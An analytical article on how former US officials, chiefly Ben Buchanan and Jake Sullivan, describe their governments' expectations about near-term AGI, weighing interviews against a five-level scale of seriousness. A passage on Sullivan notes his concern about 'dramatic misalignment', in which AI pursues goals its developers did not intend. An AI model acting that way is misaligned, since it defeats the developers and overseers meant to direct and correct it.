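# Former officials' accounts of how seriously governments took near-term AGI

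## Who is speaking, and what "taking AGI seriously" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do almost any cognitive task a human can do. Since January 2025, people who advised presidents and ministers on security and science have described in interviews, podcasts and essays what their governments believed about the arrival of AGI. The subject became widely known in March 2025, when Ben Buchanan, the Biden White House's special adviser on AI until that January, told the journalist Ezra Klein that systems resembling AGI would quite likely arrive during Donald Trump's second term. Other former officials from the Biden and Trump administrations have spoken since. Their testimony is useful mainly as evidence of what people in power expected and what they did because of it. It is weaker evidence about AGI itself, since governments can act on forecasts that ultimately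 fail and a forecast can be right even if hardly anyone in government believed it.

It matters whether an official spoke before or after leaving office. An account is what a former official says about what people inside government believed or did. An in-office statement is what an official said publicly while holding the post. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, has given both. Three days before leaving office, he called the news site Axios to warn that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe, and Axios reported the call in *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Seven months later, he gave a podcast a much longer account of how he had thought about AI while in office.

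Officials tend to avoid the word AGI or hedge it. There is no agreed test for when a system has become "general", so a prediction about AGI invites an argument over the definition before anyone discusses the substance. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China* opened with a question about how "AGI pilled" Sullivan was, slang for being convinced that AGI is near. He answered in terms of "transformative, powerful AI", then referred to AGI, powerful AI and artificial superintelligence almost interchangeably. Officials also have a bureaucratic reason to avoid the word, because a policy they can justify on other grounds does not need a contested forecast. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, Buchanan recalled that officials justified restrictions on chip sales to China by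 pointing to nuclear weapons and cryptologic modeling.

In the second Trump administration, the vocabulary also became partisan. David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Yet by October 2026 the same White House had launched a "Super Intelligence Force", using a stronger term than AGI, according to Daws (2026), *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Officials' choice of words is therefore a poor guide to what they expected.

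### The offices, and the view from each

Most of the American witnesses say they worked at "the White House". Dean Ball, who served there in 2025, explains in the newsletter Hyperdimensional that the phrase usually refers to the Executive Office of the President, a bureaucracy of several separate bodies. Most of its staff work in office buildings next to the White House.

The National Security Council (NSC), run by the national security adviser, coordinates US security policy. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology. Ball counts the NSC among the few parts of the Executive Office with real power of their own. Most of the others can only give advice: "They have no shalls at their disposal, only shoulds." An OSTP official gets things done by having a mandate from above, being close to the president, or being useful to people in other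 agencies.

The White House does little public administration itself, and it awards no grants and approves no licenses. Its staff call the departments together, work out a common position and leave the departments to carry it out. This is called the interagency process. A former White House official can therefore speak with some authority about what the staff argued for and what the departments agreed to on paper, but was less able to see what happened afterwards inside the Pentagon or the Commerce Department.

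Sullivan, as national security adviser, had the widest view of any witness so far. He said on The Cognitive Revolution that he met the leaders of all the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He also met investors, academics and technologists skeptical of AI, and convened the security agencies to ask what they were doing with the technology. But his interviewer, Nathan Labenz, described AI as a relatively small part of Sullivan's portfolio for most of his four years in the job.

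Buchanan worked on fewer subjects than Sullivan, but more closely. According to ChinaTalk, he contrasted his focus on "AI, chips, and technical issues" with the competing concerns that someone in Sullivan's job has to balance. In a later role, he also worked with the chief of staff's office and the domestic policy side. He noted that he had never worked in the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

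Ball, at OSTP, led the drafting of the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's national AI strategy, and took it through the interagency process. He compares a mid-level staffer to a man alone on the hull of a gigantic ship, trying to cut his way in with a butter knife. He also warns anyone who relies on White House sources that people who have only texted with a junior aide will tell their friends they spoke with "The White House". Former officials can be similarly imprecise when they say "we", which may mean the president and the cabinet or five colleagues down the corridor.

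### The main American witnesses

Institutional biographies and press reports confirm most of the posts and dates in the table below, with a few qualifications. Buchanan was special adviser from June 2023 to January 2025, according to Legal Tech News' *The Race for AI Supremacy Is Fundamentally About National Security* (2025). But he served in the White House for all four Biden years, including as a director on the NSC, according to the biography in Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan*. The Cipher Brief, which interviewed him while he was in office, also introduced him as an adviser to OSTP. He had come on leave from a professorship at Georgetown University. Jason Matheny hired him, according to the records behind Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny held senior White House roles from March 2021 to June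 2022 and now heads the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

Tantum Collins, Buchanan's co-author on the *Foreign Affairs* essay *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025), became an NSC director in 2023, according to its author note. But Buchanan named a "Teddy Collins", presumably the same person, in the small group that arrived at the White House in 2021. Both dates would fit if Collins first held another White House post.

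Tarun Chhabra was the NSC's coordinator for technology. Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra* gives his years and duties, which included leading the development of export control policy, and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026) lists his present posts. He has spoken at length in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* and appeared with Sasha Baker, a former Pentagon and NSC official now at OpenAI, in *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute.

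80,000 Hours' *Inside the Biden admin's AI Policy approach* dates Sullivan's Cognitive Revolution interview to August 2025. He returned to the subject on CNN's *Amanpour* (2026) and at a Harvard forum that October, which The Harvard Crimson covered in *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The Federalist Society's *Dean W. Ball* (2025) lists Ball's title and current post.

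| Witness | Post | Years in office | Where the account appeared | Work since leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Buchanan | NSC director for technology and national security; White House special adviser for AI from June 2023 | 2021–January 2025 | *The Ezra Klein Show* (March 2025); ChinaTalk (late 2025); Buchanan and Collins (November/December 2025) | Assistant professor, Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies; adviser to AI and cybersecurity companies, including Anthropic |
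| Jake Sullivan | National security adviser | 2021–2025 | The Cognitive Revolution (August 2025); CNN (February 2026); Harvard forum, in The Harvard Crimson (October 2026) | Professor, Harvard Kennedy School |
| Tarun Chhabra | Deputy assistant to the president; NSC coordinator for technology and national security | 2021–2025 | ChinaTalk; joint interview at Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute | Head of national security policy, Anthropic; visiting fellow, Hoover Institution |
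| Tantum Collins | NSC director for technology and national security | 2023–2025 | Buchanan and Collins (November/December 2025) | No later post in the *Foreign Affairs* author note |
| Dean Ball | Senior policy adviser for AI and emerging technology, OSTP | 2025 | Hyperdimensional and several exit interviews | Senior fellow, Foundation for American Innovation |

One witness works for a frontier lab and another advises one, so both have a stake in how these events are remembered. How typical they are of their former colleagues depends on who is counted. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that opposes officials moving into the industry, found more than 100 former senior Biden officials in the AI industry, including 22 at OpenAI and 14 at Anthropic. Its report, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), counts officials from any department and includes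 chipmakers, defense contractors and lobbyists in the industry. Pirate Wires looked only at people who had been involved in AI policy, 35 former Biden staffers and a further ten from a Defense Department office, and found that most of the leading figures had gone to universities and think tanks.

### Five levels of seriousness

Soon after Buchanan's interview with Klein, Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* observed that many people want policymakers to take AGI seriously, and asked what that would mean. The phrase can mean at least five things.

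| Level | What officials do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Receive briefings, meet developers, watch demonstrations | Can the official name a meeting or briefing about AGI? |
| Belief | Think AGI probable within a stated period | Would the official, at the time, have put the odds above one half? |
| Planning | Prepare for AGI in case it comes | Did staff write a plan that is of use only if AGI arrives? |
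| Priority | Rank AGI above other business | What did the official drop or postpone to make room for it? |
| Action | Spend money or political capital because of AGI | What did it cost, and would the government have done it anyway? |

Attention comes before most of the other levels in the table, but those others can easily occur separately. An official can plan for AGI without expecting it, just as governments plan for pandemics and bank runs that they think unlikely in any given year. Sullivan's position was close to this. He called AGI within a few years a "distinct possibility" to build policy around, but declined to predict it. Belief without action is just as common, since a staffer may be quite sure that AGI is coming but have no budget, no mandate and no time on the president's calendar.

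Action without belief is the case most likely to mislead, because a policy adopted despite its drawbacks looks like the strongest evidence of belief. The 2022 chip restrictions reduced American companies' sales and led to a long fight within the administration. But Buchanan, one of their main advocates, calls them a "long-overdue policy independent of AGI considerations". If he is right, a government that didn't expect AGI could have adopted the same rules, so the rules alone are little evidence of what this one expected. They are still good evidence for the weaker claim that some officials thought computing power was important.

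An invented example shows how people can confuse the levels in conversation. Anna Weller is deputy national security adviser in a mid-sized country. Over two years she attends three briefings on AGI and visits one frontier lab, where a demonstration impresses her. She asks two aides for an eight-page paper on what the government would do if a foreign company announced AGI. She puts the chance of that happening within five years at about one in six. She spends most of her week on a war at the border and perhaps an hour a month on AGI, and the government shifts no money to it.

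After leaving office, Weller tells a podcast host, "We took near-term AGI very seriously." This is true, because she paid attention and planned, which is more than most of her counterparts did. The host, who expects AGI soon and thinks taking it seriously means sharing that expectation, hears a statement of belief and gives the episode a title about the government that saw AGI coming. A hostile columnist hears a claim about priority and demands to know where the budget was. Weller didn't lie, but neither of them learned what she thought. They could have found out by asking what odds she would have given near-term AGI, or what she put off to read the eight-page paper.

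One person's view can also be mistaken for a whole government's. Suppose that one of Weller's aides put the odds at 80 percent and later says, "We believed it was coming." This is accurate for the two people who wrote the paper, but a listener who knows only that the aide worked in the prime minister's office will take it as a report on the prime minister. So for each account, it matters how many people held the view and whether any of them could decide anything, as well as how seriously they took AGI.

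### From the 2022 export controls to autumn 2026

The witnesses keep returning to a few events. The earliest is the creation of US export controls that restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. Some controls on technology for China date from Trump's first term, but the version the witnesses discuss grew out of work that Buchanan says began in 2021.

- September 2022: Sullivan gave a speech about keeping "as large a lead as possible" over rivals in certain technologies.
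- October 2022: The Commerce Department issued the new chip controls.
- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT. Buchanan takes pride in having acted on chips "before the whole world woke up".
- 2023: The administration revised the controls, using a measure of chip performance that Buchanan wishes it had chosen the first time.
- November 2023: At Biden's direction the Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).
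- October 2024: Biden signed a national security memorandum telling agencies to make more use of AI, with limits to prevent domestic surveillance and human rights abuses. Trump had not repealed it when Buchanan and Collins wrote a year later.
- January 2025: In his last days in office Biden signed an order to speed up the building of data centers and clean power. Sullivan gave his warning to Axios, and the Biden witnesses left government.
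- March 2025: Buchanan gave his interview to Klein.
- April to July 2025: The Trump administration cut China off from newer AI chips in April and reversed the decision in July. In June it renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On July 23 Trump announced the AI Action Plan that Ball had helped to write.
- Spring 2026: The White House moved to revive government review of powerful models before release, a Biden-era idea that, as Platformer noted, Trump's own officials had mocked.
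- First half of 2026: Sacks left the White House for a presidential advisory council. Another AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was due to leave by the end of June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).
- September 2026: Trump said he would appoint a new AI czar. Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems*, read the announcement as an answer to the industry's bad publicity.
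- October 2026: The White House launched the Super Intelligence Force to carry out an accord with six frontier developers. Daws reported that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, might let the companies set up their own body for safety and security standards.

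## Ben Buchanan's account of the Biden White House

Buchanan phoned Ezra Klein soon after leaving the White House. Many former Biden officials were contacting Klein to talk about their achievements, but Buchanan seemed to want to warn people about what was coming. Klein's interview with him was released on March 4 as The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025). The Buchanan quotations below come from a machine-generated transcript on the podcast site Metacast and may contain small errors.

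### The headline and the forecast

Klein opened the episode by saying that people at AI labs and in government had been telling him AGI would arrive within two to three years, during Trump's second term. He said he thought they were right.

Buchanan disliked the term AGI, but he expected "extraordinarily capable AI systems" and thought the term would fit in the next couple of years, "quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency". When Klein asked what he meant, Buchanan gave the usual definition but added, "I don't know that we'll quite see that in the next four years". He did expect something like it, with remarkable breadth and, in some cases, better than human ability. When Klein suggested that such systems could replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, Buchanan amended this to "key parts of" those jobs.

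Buchanan therefore thought it more likely than not that something close to AGI would exist by January 2029, when Trump's term ends. He did not commit to AGI in the full sense. Other people's summaries tend to omit this distinction. Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, wrote that Buchanan thought "transformative AI" would probably arrive before the end of the decade, a looser term with a later deadline. The episode's headline has no deadline or hedge, and its subject is "the government", not Buchanan. It is also in the present tense, although by March 4 Trump was president and Buchanan had been out of government for six weeks.

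Late in the interview, Buchanan called for "intellectual humility". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, took this as a gentle check on Klein's certainty about when AGI would arrive. Klein then emailed Marcus to suggest that Buchanan meant uncertainty about what to do. The context favors Klein's reading, since Buchanan immediately added that officials need to understand a policy before they adopt it. Buchanan had expressed doubt about timing earlier, in his remark about the full definition of AGI.

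### What he saw, and what the government did

Buchanan said he based his forecast on "trend lines that looked very clear" to him in the White House, where he was "decidedly not in a corporate position". This was his answer to people who regard AGI as corporate hype. He did not tell Klein which trends he meant, and he described no secret evidence.

Some of Buchanan's information came from the AI companies. He recalled that the labs rarely lobbied him for particular policies, apart from asking for help with electricity supply. They mostly told the White House to get ready: "It's coming much sooner than you think." Klein had introduced him as someone no AI lab was paying (he later advised Anthropic, among others). That was a fair point about his motives at the time, but an official with no stake in the industry can still depend on it for information.

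Buchanan also explained why the government might understand AI less well than earlier technologies. The Defense Department had paid for much of the early work on nuclear weapons, space, the internet and GPS, so it understood them and could shape them. Private companies developed modern AI largely without that money, so by default, he said, the government lacks that understanding and influence. This makes it harder to read the interview as a leak of something only the government knew.

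Buchanan was more specific about what the administration had done. The table shows where the main measures he described to Klein fall on the five levels of seriousness.

| Measure | Buchanan's description | Level | Reason to do it without near-term AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Slow China and create a lead that the United States could spend on safety and coordination | Action | Keeps advanced chips from a military rival |
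| Reporting of safety tests | The top few labs had to share their results with the government; some chief executives put the cost at one day of an employee's work | Action, at low cost | Existing models already posed some security risks |
| AI Safety Institute | Voluntary work with companies on cyber, biological and accident risks, to build expertise inside government | Planning and action | The government needed the expertise anyway |
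| Review of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify | A 2024 report found no evidence yet to justify limits, and advised continued monitoring | Attention and planning | Such models were already in wide use |
| Order on data centers and power | Speed up permits and electricity supply in the United States | Action | Demand for computing was already rising |
| Talks with economists about jobs | More "an intellectual exercise" than a policy one | Attention | Narrower AI can also displace workers |

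Marcus thought the US and British governments had set up their AI research centers largely because they believed AGI was near. Buchanan's description of the American institute doesn't depend on that belief, since a model that helps someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if it is bad at most other things.

Buchanan said in the interview that his job existed because Biden had insisted, publicly and privately, that the government could not move at its usual pace on AI. He said staff had studied how safety standards helped the early railroads and talked to Biden about it, and that Biden also thought a good deal about how AI could make workplaces worse. This is evidence that Biden paid attention to AI and wanted quick action on it, but Buchanan never said that Biden, or any department, expected AGI by a particular date.

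### From one adviser's forecast to "the government knew"

To get from the interview to the headline, a listener has to accept five premises.

1. Buchanan expected something close to AGI when he spoke to Klein. The interview establishes this, provided that "something close" stays in the sentence.

2. He already expected it while in office. This is plausible, because he says he saw the trend lines there. But he also told Klein that the trend affecting jobs was "even clearer now" than in 2023 and 2024, so his confidence may have grown, and he didn't say what odds he would have given earlier. His public statements in office and an article he wrote in 2020 are better evidence on this point than his memory.

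3. Other officials expected it too. Buchanan often says "we", as in "we were tracking" the improvement of AI. Klein went further and asked about the smart people at the White House who had believed this was coming. Buchanan replied that they had been thinking about the question, which confirms attention but not a shared forecast. Only his colleagues can supply the rest.

4. People with authority made it the government's working assumption. The inference fails here on the evidence of the interview. A working assumption would normally leave traces, such as an intelligence estimate with a date in it, a budget projection that allowed for AGI, or an instruction to departments to plan for its arrival. Buchanan mentions nothing of the kind. Even the national security memorandum of October 2024, as he describes it, was about using AI and helping the labs with security.

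5. The expectation was sound enough to count as knowledge. People can't know something that turns out to be false, and in March 2025 the forecast was still open. Marcus put the chance of AGI within two to three years at almost zero. His technical case rested on the models of early 2025, and it is an argument about the forecast, not about what officials believed.

The interview does support the smaller claim that the president's AI adviser came to expect something close to AGI by the end of Trump's term, and that he worked in a White House that followed AI closely. On the discussion forum LessWrong, commenters in a thread also titled *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* argued over whether the larger claim makes sense. One thought "the government" was too large and diffuse to know anything complicated, though individuals, teams and perhaps whole agencies could. Another replied that a government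 knows about something once it turns its attention to it. In that sense the headline is accurate about the Biden administration, but it means only that the administration was paying attention, which is the lowest of the five levels.

### Why so little, if so much was coming?

Klein shared Buchanan's forecast, which led him to press Buchanan harder than a skeptic might have. Klein said people kept telling him that perhaps the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away, but when he asked what to do about it, "things get a little hazy." He told Buchanan that the administration had done very little to hold the technology back, and that nearly all its measures were voluntary, apart from the sharing of safety data.

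Klein pressed Buchanan hardest on jobs. Buchanan said officials had talked to economists in 2023 and 2024 but knew the problem would not arrive in those years. He said any robust response would need Congress, and that was "not in the cards". Klein answered that policies begin as intellectual exercises, and asked whether officials had held meetings or at least had Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, write a brief of options. Buchanan said they definitely had not asked Claude for one, because the government still had to get over its difficulties with using AI at all. Klein called this "slightly damning".

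Buchanan said in defense of his colleagues that they were "building a foundation" for something that would arrive after they left and that the next team would have to deal with. He thought they could consistently conclude from trend lines that a transformative technology was coming soon and still have no 14-point plan for 2027. In his view, officials should understand what a measure will do before they take it. He made an exception for chip controls, which he thought were worth having in almost any future and had to come early. He expected the AI Safety Institute to give a later administration the staff and relationships it needed to decide, for example, whether to make voluntary testing mandatory.

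This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the administration regulated too little, since a rule written in 2023 for the systems of 2028 could easily have been bad. It is a weaker answer to criticism of its planning. An options paper doesn't require a vote in Congress, and one on mass job losses would have taken a few weeks of staff time. Buchanan had a direct opportunity to mention a plan made specifically for AGI but didn't mention one.

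Biden's campaign for a second term also weakens the idea that AGI would arrive under another administration. For most of 2023 and the first half of 2024, he was seeking a term that would have ended in January 2029, as Trump's will. Any official who then expected AGI by 2028 had reason to think the same administration would face it. Buchanan partly allowed for this when he said the new institutions would help the next team, "whether it was us or someone else". But if he and his colleagues thought they might be that team, the lack of a plan is harder to explain.

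Klein did not have a full plan either. A few days later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him what the federal government should do to prepare for AGI. Klein answered that it should first decide what it wanted the AI to do, and that he would like to see "a little bit of what this AI looks like" before firing people to make way for it. This is close to Buchanan's call for humility. Klein's one concrete proposal was that the government should make it easier to test drugs on animals and people if AI is about to produce many more promising candidates. He had raised the same idea with Buchanan, who said that the administration had looked at clinical trials and that the wider conversation "was starting to happen".

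The investor Marc Andreessen, a critic of the administration, has described much more drastic intentions. In a recording that Klein played, Andreessen said that he and his partner met very senior Biden staff in May 2024, who told them that in a second term two or three large companies would do all the AI work under direct government control, and that there would be no startups. Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once and that they had discussed startups and competition. He pointed to the administration's published policies, several of which promoted competition among AI companies. If Andreessen's account were accurate, it would be evidence of serious planning for very powerful AI. The published policies Buchanan cited don't support it, although they can't show what someone said in a private meeting.

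### Does the mild response disprove the belief?

Some listeners took the modest measures as proof that the government had not taken near-term AGI seriously. One commenter in the LessWrong thread wrote that the government "hasn't a clue". The commenter argued that if officials believed the labs, they would expect the companies to overturn the existing balance of power, and would nationalize or ban the work at once. Because officials did neither, the commenter concluded that they could not have understood what was coming. The commenter doubted that AGI was near, but thought that even a 10 percent chance of superintelligence by 2028 should have prompted decisive action.

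The argument works only if people who expect AGI would agree on a drastic response and have the power to carry it out. Buchanan expected something close to AGI but wanted neither a ban nor nationalization. He thought that staying ahead of China was essential and that well-chosen safety rules would speed up the use of AI. As an adviser, he couldn't have imposed a ban even if he had wanted one. A few convinced staff members in a government with other concerns might produce much the same record as Biden's: some early restrictions on a rival, a small new institute and many voluntary agreements. The mild response is therefore strong evidence against the idea that the whole government expected AGI and put it first, but we can infer little from it about what Buchanan and his closest colleagues believed.

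*The AGI Mythology*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites the Klein interview to support its view that the government under both Biden and Trump was the "chief enabler" of American companies in a race to AGI. It also argues that the promise of AGI gives governments an excuse for doing nothing about the harm AI already causes. The interview supports part of this. Klein called reaching AGI before China the controlling priority of US policy, and Buchanan accepted the premise and gave economic, military and intelligence reasons for it. But he also said he wanted to use the lead to work on safety, and possibly to coordinate with China. And a government can help its own companies against a rival's for ordinary commercial and military reasons, whatever it thinks about AGI.

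### The ChinaTalk retrospective

Buchanan gave a fuller history in the interview that ChinaTalk published in January 2026. He said he had arrived at the White House in 2021 with hypotheses about the importance of AI for national security and of computing power for AI, which he thought were sound but "couldn't prove to anyone". His confidence came from the scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve fairly predictably as developers use more computing power and data. Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, and his colleagues had expressed this intuition mathematically in a 2020 paper. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released that year, was further evidence that large investments would pay off.

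Buchanan says that events have borne these beliefs out. They concerned what makes AI improve and why that matters to states, and someone could have held all of them in 2021 without having a view on whether AGI would arrive in 2028 or 2060. Buchanan also said that when he took up AI around 2014, he found it intriguing but did not know where it was heading.

Few people shared these convictions. Buchanan named Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins. He said Jake Sullivan gave them "a lot of rope" while the world's attention was on COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Sullivan and other senior staff "heard us out", and in 2022 the government acted. In terms of the five levels, the small group had belief, and their superiors gave them attention and eventually approved action. But a superior can let a capable team pursue an idea without sharing its view of the future. Nor is the story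 evidence that AI was then a priority for the administration, since Buchanan's point is that not many people cared about it. He remembered someone in a meeting telling him, "you've worked out the theory, but what we're doing here is practice."

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the chip controls did not require assuming that AGI was near. Marcus had written that policies such as export controls "rest almost entirely on the assumption that AGI is nigh". Buchanan said the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidized chipmaking in the United States, did not require that assumption either. He called it a supply chain policy and took no credit for it.

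His emphasis had been somewhat different in March, when he told Klein that the controls could allow more time to make AI safe. That benefit matters most if very powerful systems are on the way. The two positions are compatible, since a group that cared about powerful AI could propose a measure that its colleagues accepted because of nuclear weapons and codebreaking.

Buchanan's account of the later years is also mixed. He estimated that the government hired more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to build its AI capacity. He credited several intelligence leaders, including Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, and David Cohen of the CIA, with understanding the technology. Yet for nearly all of his four years, he said, officials could not use the new AI tools on government computers, even on unclassified networks. Security rules may explain this, but it is hard to reconcile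 with the idea that the government made preparing for AGI a priority.

Buchanan said the administration had asked how AI might change the way agencies work and had offered "the very beginnings of gestures of an answer". He added that the technology was not ready in 2023 and 2024. He saw no sign that progress was slowing and thought it might be speeding up. But when the interviewer asked which big questions PhD students should work on, he began with how good AI will get, and when.

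## Jake Sullivan's account as national security adviser

Jake Sullivan was much more senior than Buchanan, and his claims about AGI are more cautious. In interviews during the year after he left the White House, he said that very powerful AI might arrive soon, though not that it probably would, and that the government had to prepare for it.

### His statements from January 2025 to February 2026

At a White House briefing on January 13, 2025, during Sullivan's last week in office, a reporter asked him to name the greatest threat to national security. He said China or Russia would be an easy answer but chose the "breathtaking speed" with which AI would transform the world, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025).

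A few days later he called Axios and warned of powerful weapons spreading widely, severe disruption to jobs and "an avalanche of misinformation". He thought the government would need a new kind of relationship with private companies because they controlled the technology. He said he was "not an AI doomer" and believed the country could seize the benefits if it managed the risks.

The most dramatic phrases in the article, such as "God-like powers", appear only in the journalists' paraphrase. The journalists also used their own words to distill his views in a passage about perfecting a technology that many people believe will be smarter than humans. In the quotations, Sullivan doesn't mention AGI or give a date for it, and none of the dangers he listed requires it. The call shows that he ranked AI very high by the end of his term, but it provides little evidence of how capable he expected AI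 to become, or when.

In an August 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan said officials had to take very seriously the possibility of "transformative, powerful AI" within a couple of years, and that he had done so in office. But he did not think it was certain to come by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because very smart people disagreed. He called his position a "planning assumption".

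Sullivan sorted AI's risks and opportunities into four groups: security, economics, society and existential questions. For the first three, he wanted officials to list specific risks and opportunities and act only where a government measure would help. He found the existential questions, such as whether superintelligence would lead to disaster or paradise, "too imponderable at the moment". When his interviewer, Nathan Labenz, took this as a lack of concern, Sullivan replied that he took these questions seriously but was less equipped to answer them. He added that work on problems such as cyberattacks and social insurance would prepare governments for the larger ones.

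Labenz replied that this order of work depends on how much time is left. Officials can learn from smaller problems first if AGI is ten years away, but if it is two years away, they may still be arguing about social insurance when it arrives. Sullivan said he would start with the concrete problems even on the shorter schedule. He mentioned *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. He had read it, sent it to many people and called technologists to ask how accurate it was. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, so those calls are evidence of what he thought after leaving government.

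Later that month, TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reported that he considered it a "distinct possibility" that the darker view of AI risk was correct. He wanted policymakers to take "dramatic misalignment", in which AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, extremely seriously. He had also used the phrase "distinct possibility" with Labenz about powerful AI arriving soon, but that is a separate claim, since someone can think AGI would be dangerous and also think it is decades away.

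In January 2026 Sullivan talked mainly about chip sales to China in The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. The next month, in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026), he discussed a *Foreign Affairs* essay he had written with Tal Feldman, who worked on AI during the Biden administration. The essay sets out eight possible worlds for competition with China. Walter Isaacson, the interviewer, asked about the world in which AGI is coming and the loser of the race cannot easily catch up, which he called "maybe the most likely". Sullivan said that many people, including the heads of major American labs, would say we are living in that world, but he did not say whether he agreed. On a related dispute, whether large language models can lead to capable robots, he said he was in no position to judge between the experts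 and that the country should bet on both sides.

### Planning for AGI without expecting it

Sullivan's planning for AGI is weak evidence that he expected it. Preparing for an event is worthwhile when its probability is greater than the cost of preparing divided by the losses that preparation would prevent if the event happened. If it costs $1 million to prepare and the preparation would save $50 million, an official should prepare at any probability above 2 percent. Planning costs a government very little and Sullivan thought the stakes were enormous, so we can infer only that he put the probability of AGI above some low threshold.

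Buchanan's "quite likely" means a probability above one half. Sullivan's "distinct possibility" could mean 10 percent or 40 percent, so it is a much weaker claim about what the White House believed. It is also easier to defend, because Sullivan only has to show that credible experts disagreed, and they did so in public. His position also fits the administration's modest record better than a confident forecast would, since an official who thought AGI merely possible might well have held some exercises and done nothing more. But the claim is hard to test, because Sullivan could say his planning assumption had been sound whether AGI arrived in 2028 or had still not arrived by 2040.

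Officials made a more definite judgment about another threat during Sullivan's time in office. In *Jake Sullivan*, a ChinaTalk interview from late 2025, Schneider asked him about Russia's nuclear threats in the autumn of 2022. Sullivan said senior intelligence officials had told Biden there was a 50 percent chance that Vladimir Putin would use tactical nuclear weapons if Russia's lines in Ukraine collapsed catastrophically and he feared losing the war. Officials ran tabletop exercises in the White House Situation Room, warned Russia directly, and asked China and others to intervene.

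Sullivan described no comparable estimate for AGI. In the same interview, he complained that people making AI strategy do not work out how confident they are that AGI is close, rather than that progress will be slower and more uneven. He was criticizing the current government and the AI companies, not the Biden White House, but he didn't offer his own time in office as an example of doing it better.

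Sullivan made one stronger claim to Labenz, that officials have to "build policy and make strategic decisions" on the basis that powerful AI may come soon. Testing this requires a decision that would have gone differently without that possibility, and the chip controls are the obvious candidate. Sullivan told Labenz that the controls were originally meant to deny a competitor something it could use against the United States. The rise of generative AI later changed officials' thinking about which technologies to restrict. By August 2025 he was also defending the controls as an advantage in the race to AGI, "powerful AI, whatever you want to call it". That was his argument for keeping the controls, and it doesn't show that he adopted them for the same reason.

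In early 2026, Sullivan told The Wire China that even before ChatGPT, "we had conviction that AI was going to transform basically everything". This is the closest he came to describing what he believed in 2022, and it resembles Buchanan's account of the small group that arrived in 2021. Sullivan expressed a strong belief in AI's importance but gave no date for the transformation.

When Schneider asked which issues he had decided to drive personally, Sullivan named domestic industrial policy, technology and national security, competition with China, and alliances. Under technology he mentioned chip controls, biotechnology, quantum computing and clean energy. AI was one reason for the chip controls, but he did not list it separately.

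### The Situation Room exercise

The best evidence that the Biden White House made a plan specifically for AGI is a classified exercise that Sullivan says he started. TIME reported that in 2022 he "kicked off" a series of planning meetings to prepare the government in case AGI arrived. Officials from the Defense, State, Energy and Commerce Departments, OSTP and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence met in the Situation Room and tried to anticipate how the United States and China would act in an AI race.

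In early January 2026, The Verge described an exercise that ranged from trade wars to real wars and "possibly even the arrival of AGI". The reporter, Tina Nguyen, then asked Sullivan about it. The two articles mix quotes from him with the reporters' summaries, as the table shows.

| Detail | Where it appears | Sullivan's quoted words? |
|---|---|---|
| The process began in 2022 | TIME, which attributes it to Sullivan; The Verge's introduction | No |
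| Its purpose was to prepare for the possible arrival of AGI | TIME, which attributes it to Sullivan; The Verge's introduction says "possibly" | No |
| Officials from six departments and offices took part | TIME, which attributes it to Sullivan | No |
| Officials played American and Chinese actions against each other | TIME | Yes |
| The scenarios assumed that export controls would continue | The Verge | Yes |

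The date matters because it would have been remarkably early for a White House to prepare for AGI before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The Verge, like TIME, gives the year as 2022 but does not independently confirm it. Nguyen told Sullivan that she had read about the exercise in TIME, and her question mentioned neither 2022 nor AGI. He therefore confirmed that there were AI race scenarios, but not when the process began or whether it included AGI.

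His answer also makes the date a little less certain. He said the scenarios presumed "continuity of the export control policy", which the Commerce Department issued in October 2022. Officials could have run the scenarios in the last months of that year, earlier if they already knew the policy was coming, or later, since the process that Sullivan "kicked off" in 2022 may have lasted for years. A start in 2022 is plausible, particularly as his staff were then working on the chip controls, but the date rests on his recollection about three years later, as paraphrased by a journalist. Even if the process did start then, the discussion of AGI may not date from the first meeting.

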